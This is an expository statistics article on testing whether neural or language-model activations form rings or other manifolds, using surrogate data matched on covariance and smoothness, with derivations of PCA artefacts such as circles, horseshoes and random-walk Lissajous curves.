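# Testing manifold claims against surrogate data with matched covariance and smoothness

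## What a manifold claim says and how surrogate data test it

A manifold claim is a claim that activity vectors lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional shape, such as a ring, an arch or a torus. Neuroscientists make such claims about the firing rates of many neurons at once, and language model researchers make them about the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each word of its input. To test a manifold claim statistically with surrogate data, a researcher builds many artificial datasets that share chosen properties with the real one but are otherwise random, measures the claimed structure in both the real and artificial datasets, and checks whether the real one stands out.

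For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reported that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the months of the year and the days of the week in circles. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add months or days, wrapping around at the end of the year or week.

### Twelve vectors and two matrices

Suppose a researcher runs a language model on many sentences that contain the word "April" and records the activity at that word. Each sentence yields a vector of d numbers, one for each unit (a coordinate of the internal state in a language model, or a neuron in a brain). The average of these vectors is the condition mean for April. In general, a condition mean is the average activity vector over all inputs that share one value of a label, so the twelve months give twelve condition means. The month is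 the index here, meaning the ordered variable along which the researcher follows the activity. In other datasets, the index is time, the position of a word in a text, or the layer of a network.

The data matrix X is formed by stacking the twelve means as rows and subtracting each column's mean from that column. It has K = 12 rows and d columns, where d is often in the thousands. Everything that follows uses two products of X with itself.

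- The unit covariance is proportional to XᵀX. It is a d by d matrix, and each entry measures how strongly two units rise and fall together across the months.
- The Gram matrix is G = XXᵀ. It is only 12 by 12, and each entry is the inner product of two months' vectors.

The Gram matrix fixes all distances between the months, because the squared distance between rows i and j is Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ. It therefore fixes the shape that the twelve points make, up to rotation and reflection. Most published pictures of such shapes use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most, and plot the points along the first two or three. PCA adds no information about the shape, because the full set of PCA coordinates gives back the same Gram matrix, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes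 the geometry of model representations*.

The unit covariance, XᵀX, stays the same however the twelve monthly rows are ordered. The order shows up only in the Gram matrix, as smoothness, which is the degree to which nearby index values have similar activity. For example, April and May have a large inner product, while April and October have a small or negative one. A researcher can measure smoothness by the autocovariance (the average covariance between values a given distance apart) or describe it by a kernel, a function that returns the covariance for any pair of index values.

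Data are stationary if the covariance between two index values depends only on the distance between them. Months are approximately stationary. Karkada and colleagues found that the frequency with which two months occur near each other in text depends only on the interval between them. They used this symmetry to derive a Gram matrix that agreed well with the Gram matrices of real word vectors and a large language model. The interval wraps around the year, so December is one step from January and no two months are more than six steps apart. Stationarity therefore reduces the number of free entries in a symmetric 12 by 12 matrix from 78 to seven.

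### What the claim asserts, and what a picture leaves open

For the months, the manifold claim is that the twelve vectors lie near a closed curve, in calendar order, and that this curve occupies only a few of the available dimensions. The usual evidence is a plot of the first two principal components in which the months form a ring. The plot suggests such a curve, but it is weaker evidence than it appears.

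Twelve centred points can span up to eleven dimensions, but the plot shows only two. Points that lie on a circle in that plane may scatter widely in the other nine dimensions.

A manifold is continuous, but twelve condition means are separate points, so the researcher has to interpolate the curve between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined such a curve for the days of the week, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged activity over template sentences to get seven condition means and fitted a smooth closed curve through them. They then pushed the model's activity around this curve at constant speed from an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed rapidly in between, which looks more like seven separate states than a continuous variable. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activity by at most 6.3 degrees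 around the ring, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. The seven means do form a ring, but on this evidence the arcs between them do not represent anything.

The calendar order of the points is easy to misread, because smooth variation alone tends to lay points out in order along a curve. Twelve labelled points can go around a circle in 11! (about 40 million) different orders, and only two of these, clockwise and anticlockwise, follow the calendar. If the month vectors were independent random draws, the chance of a correct ring would be about one in 20 million. We can't use that figure to judge whether the ring goes beyond what covariance and smoothness already imply, because neighbouring months have similar activity and so their vectors are not independent.

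Visual inspection is also unreliable. In *Surrogate time series*, a review of the method, Schreiber and Schmitz (1999) showed a series with violent, irregular bursts that a neuroscientist might interpret as neurons synchronising. The correct explanation was the one they call "least interesting". They had generated a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise, then cubed every value. A random series with the same distribution of values and the same autocorrelation bursts in the same way.

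### The test in order

The test begins with a null hypothesis, a simple account of the data without the claimed structure. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Galdrikian and colleagues, 1991), an early version of the founding paper, calls it "the too-simple explanation", which a researcher hopes to show is inadequate. For the months, the null hypothesis could be that the twelve vectors are random apart from their unit covariance and smoothness.

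Next, the researcher builds the surrogate datasets. Each is a 12 by d matrix that matches X on the chosen statistics and has no other structure.

The test statistic is a single number that measures the claimed structure. For a ring, one might project the twelve months onto the plane of the first two principal components, measure each month's distance from the centre, and divide the standard deviation of those distances by their mean, which gives zero for a perfect circle. The computation has to be identical for data and surrogates, including fitting a new plane to each surrogate, because reusing the plane fitted to the real months would favour the real months. Researchers also have to choose the statistic before looking at the data. Schreiber and Schmitz warn that tuning it to the real dataset, even informally, makes a fair comparison impossible.

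Finally, the researcher sorts all the values and finds the rank of the real one. If the null hypothesis is true and the surrogates represent it faithfully, the real value is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to have any rank. With 39 surrogates, it would be the largest or smallest of the 40 values by chance 5% of the time.

A test's size is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. The researcher sets the size in advance, but the power depends on the structure of the data and on how sensitive the statistic is to it. We can therefore conclude little from a failure to reject alone, because the null hypothesis may be true or the statistic may not detect the structure that is there. Rejection means that a value like the observed one would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true. It does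 not prove the null hypothesis false, or even improbable, as Theiler and Prichard note in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*. The null hypothesis can also be false for reasons other than a ring in the data.

### Constrained and typical realisations

Surrogates can share a statistic with the data exactly or only on average, and the difference affects the result. Constrained realisations all have the same value of the statistic as the real dataset. Typical realisations are drawn from a fitted model, so their individual values differ slightly from the real one.

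Theiler and Prichard use a simple problem to show why the method of generating surrogate data matters. They test whether a list of numbers comes from a Gaussian distribution of unknown mean and variance. The typical approach is to estimate the mean and variance and draw new lists from the Gaussian with those values. The constrained approach also shifts and rescales each new list so that its sample mean and variance equal those of the data. They first used the average fourth power of the numbers as the test statistic, a deliberately poor choice. For a Gaussian centred on zero, it equals three times the square of the variance, so it depends heavily on a quantity that is unspecified under the null hypothesis.

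The test performed poorly with typical realisations. The researchers had set its size at 5%, but in 5,000 simulated trials at each sample length it almost never rejected a true null hypothesis. It also failed to reject the null for many lists from a uniform distribution, where it should have. The variance differed from one surrogate to the next, which spread their fourth powers over a wide range. The real value fell in the middle of that range because the model had been fitted to the real list. Constrained realisations removed the variation in variance, which brought the size back to 5% and raised the power to about that of a well-chosen statistic.

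Another cure is to choose a pivotal statistic, meaning one whose distribution is the same for every process the null hypothesis allows. Dividing the fourth moment by the squared variance gives such a statistic for the Gaussian problem. In the month example, the radius of the ring in raw activity units would be a bad choice for typical surrogates, because it grows with the overall scale of the activity. The ratio of spread to mean radius removes the scale, but it is still not pivotal, because its distribution also depends on how smooth the data are. For most interesting measures of shape, nobody knows a pivotal version.

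This is the main attraction of constrained surrogates, and it justifies overfitting that would be unacceptable in a model. Phase randomisation, which keeps the strength of each frequency in a series and scrambles its timing, in effect fits n/2 parameters to n data points. Theiler and Prichard call it an "atrociously overfit" model but still recommend it. On 512 points from a chaotic system, with a statistic designed to be sensitive to autocorrelation, the test detected the nonlinearity with phase-randomised surrogates but not with surrogates from a fitted linear model. Constrained surrogates are useless for putting error bars on an estimate, however, because the same close fit suppresses variation that real repetitions of the experiment would show.

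Exact matching is not always possible. Tensor maximum-entropy surrogates match the covariances along each axis of the data only in expectation, and draws from a fitted Gaussian process are also typical realisations. The test statistic must therefore be chosen more carefully with either method.

### From chaos to neural populations

The method of surrogate data builds on older ideas. Ronald Fisher had proposed the permutation test by the middle of the twentieth century, and in 1963 the statistician G. A. Barnard suggested simulating the null hypothesis when no formula for the statistic's distribution exists. The method got its name and present form from a dispute over evidence for chaos. Physicists were estimating fractal dimensions from short, noisy recordings, and ordinary autocorrelation could produce estimates that falsely indicated chaos. In *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*,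 Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) proposed computing the same estimate on random series with the same power spectrum, and tried this on data from fluid convection, brain waves and sunspots. They imagined a hierarchy of null hypotheses, starting with independent noise, each preserving more properties of the data than the last. By 1999 Schreiber and Schmitz had reviewed algorithms for several simultaneous channels. In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham applied the idea to recordings of neural populations, where striking structure might also be an expected byproduct of correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions.

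Their two-neuron example shows why plain shuffling, the lowest level of the hierarchy, is an inadequate control. A readout, here a weighted sum of the two neurons' activity, is tuned to the experimental condition and captures 99% of the variance in the data. Shuffling reduces this figure to 61%, so the readout appears to be a significant finding about how the pair encodes the condition (P < 0.001). Compared with surrogates that keep the original covariances, however, the result is not significant (P = 0.34).

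If two neurons have equal variance and correlation r, the best single direction through their joint activity holds a share (1 + |r|)/2 of the total variance, so a correlation of 0.98 is enough for 99%. Shuffling each neuron's values separately pushes the correlation towards zero and the share towards one half, or somewhat above it in a small sample. Any strongly correlated pair will therefore have a larger share than its shuffled versions, whatever the neurons encode. The tiny P-value is evidence that the two neurons are not independent, which was already clear.

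Shuffling the month vectors fails in a similar way. Permuting whole rows preserves the covariance between units but destroys the smoothness across months, and permuting each column separately destroys both. Either way, the surrogates are jagged where the real data are smooth, so a calendar-ordered ring will score better than nearly all of them.

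## Curves that smooth data produce without further structure

Smoothness alone is enough to arrange points for the twelve months on a ring in calendar order. If activity varies smoothly along an index and is otherwise random, its first two principal components trace a circle when the index wraps around and an arch when the index has two ends. Both shapes follow from the Gram matrix, and for simple kernels a researcher can calculate by hand how much of the variance the two components explain.

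### Why the principal components are waves

Suppose the activity of each of d units is an independent random function of the index, and all the functions share one stationary kernel, g. Each entry of the Gram matrix is a sum over units, so with thousands of units the random deviations largely cancel, and the entry in row r and column s is close to d × g(r − s). If the units are correlated, the deviations cancel less because there are effectively fewer independent units, but the average Gram matrix keeps the same form.

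This kind of matrix, whose entries are constant along each diagonal, is called a Toeplitz matrix. On a ring the distances also wrap around, so each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes the matrix circulant.

The principal components come from the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix. These are the vectors that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the stretching factor is the eigenvalue. The same set of eigenvectors works for every circulant matrix, whatever its entries: the Fourier modes, which are waves that complete a whole number k of cycles around the ring. To check this, write ω for the complex number exp(2π√−1/K), so that the wave with k cycles has the value ω^(ks) at point s. Multiplying the wave by the kernel matrix and writing m for r − s gives, at point r,

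Σₛ g(r − s) ω^(ks) = ω^(kr) × Σₘ g(m) ω^(−km).

The sum on the right does not depend on r, so the wave is only multiplied by a constant. Because g is the same in both directions around the ring, this constant simplifies to λₖ = Σₘ g(m) cos(2πkm/K).

The sine and the cosine with k cycles share an eigenvalue, so together they span a plane. A point's coordinate on a principal component is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. Leaving out the common factor d, point r therefore sits at

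√(2λₖ/K) × (cos(2πkr/K), sin(2πkr/K)).

The distance of point r from the centre is the same for every r. For k = 1 the points lie on a circle, evenly spaced and in index order. The wave with k = 0 is constant, so subtracting the column means removes it. For typical smooth kernels the eigenvalues fall as k rises, so the k = 1 circle takes up the first two principal components.

These results do not depend on what the units are. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) derived the same link between principal components and Fourier modes for physical systems whose statistics do not change when the lattice is shifted.

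### Twelve points on a ring

One example uses twelve evenly spaced points around a circle and the kernel g(x) = exp(cos x − 1), where x is the angle between two points. The kernel falls smoothly with distance, and its values at zero to six steps are 1, 0.8746, 0.6065, 0.3679, 0.2231, 0.1547 and 0.1353. Each row of the kernel matrix contains the first and last of these values once and the other five twice, because each point has one point opposite it and two points at every distance from one to five steps.

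The total variance is the sum of the diagonal, which is 12. The constant wave accounts for

λ₀ = 1 + 2(0.8746 + 0.6065 + 0.3679 + 0.2231 + 0.1547) + 0.1353 = 5.589,

and centring removes it, leaving 6.411. For the wave with one cycle, each kernel value is multiplied by the cosine of its angle:

λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.8746 × 0.8660 + 0.6065 × 0.5 + 0 − 0.2231 × 0.5 − 0.1547 × 0.8660) − 0.1353 = 2.495.

Two eigenvectors have this eigenvalue, so the circular plane holds 2 × 2.495 / 6.411, or 78%, of the centred variance.

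Tabulated values of the modified Bessel functions Iₖ give the same figure. The kernel expands into waves as exp(cos x) = I₀(1) + 2 Σₖ Iₖ(1) cos kx, so the share of wave k is 2Iₖ(1) / (e − I₀(1)), where the denominator is 2.7183 − 1.2661 = 1.4522.

| Cycles around the ring | Iₖ(1) | Share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5652 | 77.8% |
| 2 | 0.1357 | 18.7% |
| 3 | 0.0222 | 3.1% |
| 4 to 6 | 0.0030 in total | 0.4% |

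With enough units, these twelve points would score almost perfectly on the ring statistic from the previous section and fall in the correct order, even though each unit is a random function and the only structure built in is a kernel that wraps around.

The 78% depends on the length scale. In the more general kernel exp(κ(cos x − 1)), a larger κ makes similarity fall off faster. The first plane holds 94% of the centred variance for κ = 0.25 and 45% for κ = 4. A large share in two dimensions therefore mostly reflects how slowly activity changes along the index. The kernel also assumes that the index wraps around. As a null hypothesis for the months, it assumes that December resembles January as much as June resembles July, so a test against it can't be evidence for that resemblance.

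The smaller planes can also be misleading. In the plane with two cycles, points six steps apart coincide, so January would fall on July, February on August, and so on. In the plane with three cycles, the twelve months fall on four spots, with three months at each. Both patterns are harmonics of the same smooth kernel, though a researcher who saw either might look for a code for half-years or seasons. Plotting a component from one plane against a component from another gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Plotting one cycle against two gives a figure of eight or part of a parabola, depending on the relative phase.

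### Arches and horseshoes

Time, token position and layer have two ends, so under stationarity their Gram matrices are Toeplitz but not circulant. The Fourier modes are then only approximate eigenvectors, but *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling* (De Leeuw, 2008) explains the shape with a symmetry argument. Reversing the index preserves the distances between positions, so it leaves a Toeplitz matrix unchanged. Reversal must therefore map any eigenvector whose eigenvalue is not repeated to itself or its negative. Centring destroys the Toeplitz pattern but keeps the reversal symmetry.

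For many smooth kernels, symmetric and antisymmetric eigenvectors alternate when ordered by eigenvalue. After centring, the first eigenvector runs from negative at one end of the index to positive at the other, and the second has equal values at the two ends and the opposite sign in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. De Leeuw notes that every stationary series has a Toeplitz covariance matrix, so the argument applies to far more than one kernel, although the alternation needs a further condition that not every Toeplitz matrix meets.

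The same effect is easier to picture in terms of distances. The squared distance between rows r and s is about 2d × (g(0) − g(r − s)). It grows with separation at first, then levels off once g has fallen to zero, so all widely separated pairs of moments in a long recording are about equally distant. *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling*, a demonstration from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, isolates the effect of this leveling off using multidimensional scaling (MDS). MDS reconstructs a map of points from a table of their distances and agrees with PCA when the distances are Euclidean. It recovers the points' positions from the true distances, but capping the large distances and leaving the small ones unchanged bends the map into a horseshoe.

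*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) solves a case of this exactly. The points are evenly spaced along an interval of length 1, and MDS takes 1 − exp(−distance) as the squared distance between each pair. For a point at position x, the first two coordinates are, up to scaling and a constant, sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)). A wave of frequency a has the eigenvalue 1/(1 + a²), which gives 0.069 for the first coordinate and 0.024 for the second. The eigenvalues sum to ½ − 1/e, or 0.132, so the bent curve holds about 70% of the variance, 52% in the first coordinate and 18% in the second. The sine reaches its extremes shortly before the ends of the interval, so the tips of the curve turn inwards like those of a horseshoe.

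Diaconis and colleagues analyzed how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted in 669 votes in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often the two voted differently. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) of these distances produced two horseshoes, one for each party. In their model, each party lies along a straight line from left to right, and a bill splits the line at a random point, with everyone on one side voting against everyone on the other. The model reproduces both horseshoes without a curved political space.

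The order of members along the curves was still informative. It mostly agreed with the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, a group that scores legislators on 20 selected votes. Some Republicans were exceptions. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht both scored 15% because each took the liberal side three times, but they never did so on the same bill, and MDS put them far apart. A horseshoe can therefore be good evidence of an ordering even when its bend, the part that looks like a manifold, adds no information.

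Other fields knew this pattern long before neuroscientists plotted population activity. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect, and David Kendall encountered it in 1970 while trying to put archaeological finds in date order. Ecologists see it when they compare species counts along a gradient such as altitude. Some ecologists developed methods for flattening the curve because, as De Leeuw reports, they considered it a mathematical artefact that wasted a dimension.

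### The random walk

A random walk is smooth in the sense that each position is close to the last. It is not stationary, because it drifts away from its starting point, but its principal components are still waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the case where the number of dimensions d is much larger than the number of steps n.

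Each position is the previous one plus a random step, xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ. Let the rows of X be the positions and the rows of R the steps. Then SX = R, where S has 1 on the diagonal and −1 just below it. In very many dimensions, independent random steps are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so RRᵀ is close to the identity matrix after rescaling. The Gram matrix before centring, XXᵀ, is then approximately (SᵀS)⁻¹.

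The matrix SᵀS has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it, apart from one corner entry. For a long walk it behaves like a circulant matrix, with waves as eigenvectors and eigenvalues 2(1 − cos(πk/n)). For small k these are close to π²k²/n². Inverting the matrix inverts the eigenvalues, so component k of the walk has a variance proportional to n²/(π²k²). The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, which makes the total n²/6 and the share of component k

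(n²/(π²k²)) / (n²/6) = 6/(π²k²).

The first component therefore explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, or 76% together, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to about 80%. Twelve components explain 95%. (The total printed in their derivation, n(n + 1)/2, is for the walk before centring and is about three times too large. They then require the shares to add up to one, which gives the correct formula.)

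The position at step t on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first component goes through half a cycle, so it moves steadily from one extreme to the other even though the walk is random. The second goes through a full cycle, out and back. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives an exact parabola. The third against the first gives an S-shaped cubic, and higher pairs give more complex Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched these curves and the predicted variances. Steps with unequal variances in different directions gave the same curves. The theory requires only that the noise fill many more dimensions than there are steps, and in five dimensions the plot of a random walk still looks irregular.

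They also varied how long past steps affect the walk's position, by adding a pull back towards the origin. If the pull removes a fraction α of the displacement at each step, this effect lasts roughly 1/α steps. Over 1,000 steps, α = 0.0001 left the curves almost unchanged, α = 0.001 distorted them visibly, and α = 0.1 made them unrecognisable. A clean arch therefore suggests that the recording spans at most a few correlation lengths. A long recording of quickly changing activity should not produce an arch in this way.

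The same paper also compares random walks with real networks. At the time, researchers were visualising training by applying PCA to a network's parameters as they changed, and had noticed that two components captured most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps, compressed the parameters to 30,000 dimensions by random projection, and applied PCA to stretches of 1,500 steps. The trajectories looked almost identical to those of random walks, apart from extra variance along the first component, which they attributed to a steady drift. A linear classifier trained on a smaller image dataset looked more like a random walk with a pull back towards a centre.

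ResNet-50-v2 learned to classify about 71% of unseen images correctly, so its training was not just random drift. But the plot can't distinguish learning from drift, because both can produce Lissajous curves.

### Shifted copies of one signal

Principal component analysis (PCA) of neural recordings can also produce waves when no signal in the data oscillates. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that oscillating components appear when signals are smooth in time or space, and also when they are copies of a brief signal shifted in time. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on this result, compares PCA of smooth signals to a low-pass filter. Very different signals can have similar slow components, so very different datasets can have similar principal components, which makes it hard to tell what produced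 them.

The effect of time shifts is easiest to see when they are small. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, explain it in an appendix with a Taylor expansion. Suppose that every neuron responds to a stimulus with the same bump of activity f(t), but with its own delay τ. Then

f(t − τ) ≈ f(t) − τ f′(t) + ½τ² f″(t).

Every neuron's activity is a mixture of the same three time courses, in proportions that depend on its delay. The bump f has a single peak, its slope f′ has a peak and a trough, and f″ has a trough between two peaks. PCA recovers combinations of these, and each successive component has one more swing than the last, much like Fourier modes. Plotting f against f′ gives a closed loop. A population in which each neuron fires once and then stops can therefore appear to go around a cycle.

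Large shifts again produce a circulant covariance matrix. Konstantin (2012) built a jagged signal from 50 random levels, each held for five positions, and made 1,000 copies, each rotated by a random amount, with values that fell off one end reappearing at the other. PCA returned smooth sine waves. Because every rotation is equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them around the loop, so the eigenvectors are Fourier modes. The original signal affects only their order, with its strongest frequencies first.

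### Misreadings, and turning points that carry meaning

The same problem arises in maps of human genetic variation. People tend to have children with others who live nearby, so gene frequencies are similar in neighbouring places and diverge with distance. For decades researchers mapped the principal components of this variation and read the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008 John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that such patterns also arise in simulated populations in which people mix only with their neighbours. The waves can therefore appear whether or not a migration took place. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2012), Frichot, Schoville and colleagues responded with a version of PCA that models the local correlation explicitly, so that it no longer hides the signs of specific migrations.

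A similar mistake happened in research on neural networks. In an informal account, one researcher describes how he and a colleague ran a sampler, a procedure that explores a network's parameters in noisy steps, on a network trained to do modular addition. The sampler looked stable on all their large-scale measurements. But when they plotted its path along the first two principal components, they saw a clean curve and concluded that the sampler was drifting in some hidden direction. He later applied PCA to a plain random walk in a few hundred dimensions and got nearly the same curve.

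He had also seen such curves in plots that follow a network's activity from layer to layer, where the first component was interpreted as something that builds up with depth and the second as something that peaks in the middle layers and fades. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the totals form a walk by construction. Even if the outputs were random and nearly perpendicular, the first component would build up and the second would peak halfway.

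Another researcher replied that people can also dismiss these curves too quickly. He argued that if a system develops in stages, the first component tends to track that development, and the second tends to turn halfway through it, even when that is far from halfway in elapsed time. He had noticed this in a few systems but had only part of a proof, so it remains a conjecture.

In a random walk with steps of constant size, the second principal component turns halfway through the record. It also turns there in stationary data, because of the symmetry of a Toeplitz matrix. A turn well away from the middle is therefore evidence that activity changed faster in one part of the record than in another. It is weaker evidence for stages, because a random walk whose steps shrink over time also turns early. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that walks with exponentially shrinking steps resemble the path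 of a whole neural network training run. Testing whether a turn marks a stage would therefore require surrogates that slow down in the same way as the data.

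## Choosing which statistics the surrogate must preserve

A surrogate should share every feature that could explain the result without the claimed structure, such as slowing down, which can explain an early turn. But each added constraint removes some of the randomness the test depends on, and a researcher can easily remove all of it. Two short results about orthogonal matrices show where this happens. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix Q with QQᵀ = I. Multiplying a set of vectors by Q rotates or reflects them together, without changing their lengths or the angles between them.

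### Matching the Gram matrix fixes the shape

If a surrogate Y has the same Gram matrix as the data X, so that YYᵀ = XXᵀ, then Y = XQ for some d by d orthogonal matrix Q.

To prove this, take the perpendicular unit eigenvectors uᵢ of the shared Gram matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ are above zero, and define

vᵢ = Xᵀuᵢ / √λᵢ and wᵢ = Yᵀuᵢ / √λᵢ.

The vᵢ are orthonormal because vᵢ·vⱼ = uᵢᵀXXᵀuⱼ / √(λᵢλⱼ), which is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The wᵢ are also orthonormal, because Y has the same Gram matrix. Some orthogonal matrix Q therefore satisfies vᵢᵀQ = wᵢᵀ for every i. Since X = Σᵢ √λᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ and Y = Σᵢ √λᵢ uᵢwᵢᵀ, it follows that Y = XQ.

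Q moves the twelve months as one rigid body, so the distances and angles between them stay the same. The curvature also stays the same. A simple way to estimate it is to draw a circle through three neighbouring points, and the circle's radius depends only on the distances between them. Persistent homology, which finds holes in a set of points by linking those within a growing distance of each other, also uses only distances. All these statistics have the same value on the data and on every surrogate, so a test based on them can't reject the null hypothesis, however clear the ring is.

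Surrogates of this kind are still useful for claims about individual units. Suppose each unit is active in only one month. After multiplication by a random Q, nearly every unit responds a little to every month, although the twelve vectors keep their arrangement. A statistic that measures how selective single units are can therefore differ between the data and the surrogates.

### Matching the unit covariance fixes the variance explained

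By the same proof applied to the transposed matrices, if YᵀY = XᵀX, then Y = PX for some K by K orthogonal matrix P. Each row of Y is then a mixture of the rows of X, so the surrogate vector for April contains some of every month. The Gram matrix changes from G to PGPᵀ, and the distances between the rows generally change with it.

The variance along each principal component is the same in every surrogate, because it is an eigenvalue of the unit covariance. In the example of twelve smooth random points on a ring, the first two components held 78% of the variance, and they would in every surrogate too. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², is a common estimate of how many dimensions the activity occupies. It is about 3.1 for that example and for all its surrogates. A researcher who wants to show that activity is unusually low-dimensional therefore can't use surrogates that match the unit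 covariance exactly.

Statisticians already use random matrices of this kind. In *Rotation tests*, Langsrud replaces the permutations of a permutation test with random rotations. The method assumes Gaussian data and conditions on sufficient statistics, which contain all the information in the data about the unknown parameters. For independent Gaussian rows, these are the column means and the unit covariance. Random mixing preserves both as long as P leaves a constant column unchanged. In *A Rotation Test to Verify Latent Structure*, Perry and Owen (2010) use random rotations to check whether a hidden variable in a regression is real or only an artefact of correlated errors.

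For the months, the test's weak point is its assumption that the rows are independent. The smooth random functions from the previous section trace a nearly perfect circle, and mixing their rows at random scatters the points across the plane. The test would reject the null hypothesis, but only because the rows vary smoothly, which the researcher already knew.

Adding the Gram matrix to the constraints does not help. If Y matches both matrices exactly and no two nonzero eigenvalues are equal, each wᵢ must be vᵢ or −vᵢ. The only possible surrogates are then copies of the data with the signs of some principal components flipped. Twelve centred months have at most eleven components, so there are at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 such copies, all with the same shape. Equal eigenvalues also allow rotations within a plane, but these leave the shape unchanged.

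To test the shape of a few condition means, a researcher therefore has to preserve a summary of their smoothness. One option is a kernel that depends only on the distance between months and does not wrap around, so that December is eleven steps from January. Suppose the correlation is 0.8746 at one step, as in the earlier example, and zero at eleven. Squared distance is proportional to one minus the correlation, so in the surrogates December should be about √(1/0.1254) = 2.8 times as far from January as neighbouring months are from each other. On an evenly spaced closed ring, that ratio is 1. These surrogates are as smooth as the data but do not have to close, so a researcher can use them to test whether the ring closes.

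### A ring of means and a ring of points

A researcher who reports that activity forms a ring may be describing the twelve condition means or the thousands of individual activations averaged to produce them. These two claims depend on different statistics, so they need different surrogates.

Second-order statistics, which are averages of products of two activity values, determine whether condition means form a ring. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) develops this point for recordings of brain activity by treating each unit's responses across the conditions as one draw from a probability distribution. The second moment of that distribution is the Gram matrix divided by the number of units, so it determines the shape formed by the condition means even if the distribution is not Gaussian.

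They also show that the second moment determines how well another part of the brain could read out any feature of the conditions. A feature, such as a wave that peaks in July, can be written as a vector f with one value per condition. If the noise is Gaussian, with equal variance in every condition and unit and no correlations between them, the quality of the best linear readout depends only on fᵀGf. In the twelve-point example, a feature with one cycle per year has a signal-to-noise ratio about 25 times that of an equally large feature with three cycles, because the corresponding eigenvalues of G differ by that factor. The second moment also limits nonlinear readouts, since they too must distinguish the conditions to assign values to them.

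The second moment does not specify how responses are distributed across individual units. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte give the example of a population whose units respond to condition A or to condition B but never to both, which can have the same second moment as a population of units with mixed responses. The difference would affect a neuron that receives input from only part of the population, but it does not change the shape of the ring.

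Matching the covariance does not preserve a circle in the individual activations. If the activations lie exactly on a circle of radius R, spread evenly around it, each of the two coordinates has variance R²/2 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance fills the disc and is densest at the centre. Its squared distance from the centre follows an exponential distribution with mean R², so a share 1 − exp(−¼), or 22%, of its points lie within R/2 of the centre, where the circle has none.

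The covariance is identical in the two cases, so the hole must show up in higher-order statistics. For example, the average fourth power of the distance from the centre, divided by the square of the average squared distance, is 1 for the circle and 2 for the Gaussian cloud. A surrogate can therefore match the unit covariance without having the hole built in. A surrogate that matched the full Gram matrix of the activations would have it built in, because that matrix determines the distance between every pair of points, but a table of the distances between ten thousand points is not a simpler explanation of their shape.

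Neither kind of ring implies the other. Suppose the twelve means lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius R, and the activations for each month scatter around their mean as a Gaussian with standard deviation s in each direction. Near the centre, at a distance r, the logarithm of the density changes by about

r²(R² − 2s²) / (4s⁴).

This is negative once s exceeds R/√2, or 71% of the radius. Beyond that point the activations are densest at the centre, even though the monthly means still form a perfect ring. Conversely, if the activations form a ring with an empty centre but a point's position on it is unrelated to the month, all twelve means fall close to the centre.

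Randomly mixing the rows gives suitable surrogates for testing whether the cloud has an empty centre, if the activations are independent of each other. Each surrogate row is a weighted sum of thousands of real ones, so it is close to Gaussian, and the covariance between units is exactly the same as in the real data. Rejection means the cloud is probably not Gaussian, but it doesn't establish a continuous ring, because a dozen separate clusters arranged in a circle also leave the centre empty.

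Successive moments of a recording are not independent. A slowly changing random signal may circle the centre once or twice by chance without crossing it, so its surrogates also need to change slowly.

### What each kind of surrogate preserves

Phase randomisation produces surrogates with the required smoothness. *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables* (Prichard and Theiler, 1994) describes a method that adds the same random phase to all the series at each frequency. This preserves every circular correlation within and between the series, at every time lag, because those correlations depend on the cross-spectrum, which depends on the phases only through the differences between them. Circular correlations treat the end of the recording as if it were joined to the beginning.

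Adding the same phases to every unit is a special case of mixing the rows. It applies one length-preserving operation to every column of X, so the surrogate is PX for some orthogonal P, and the variance explained by each principal component stays constant. P is also circulant, since the operation treats every position along the index alike. If the Gram matrix is circulant too, as it is for a perfectly stationary ring, the two can be multiplied in either order, and

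PGPᵀ = GPPᵀ = G.

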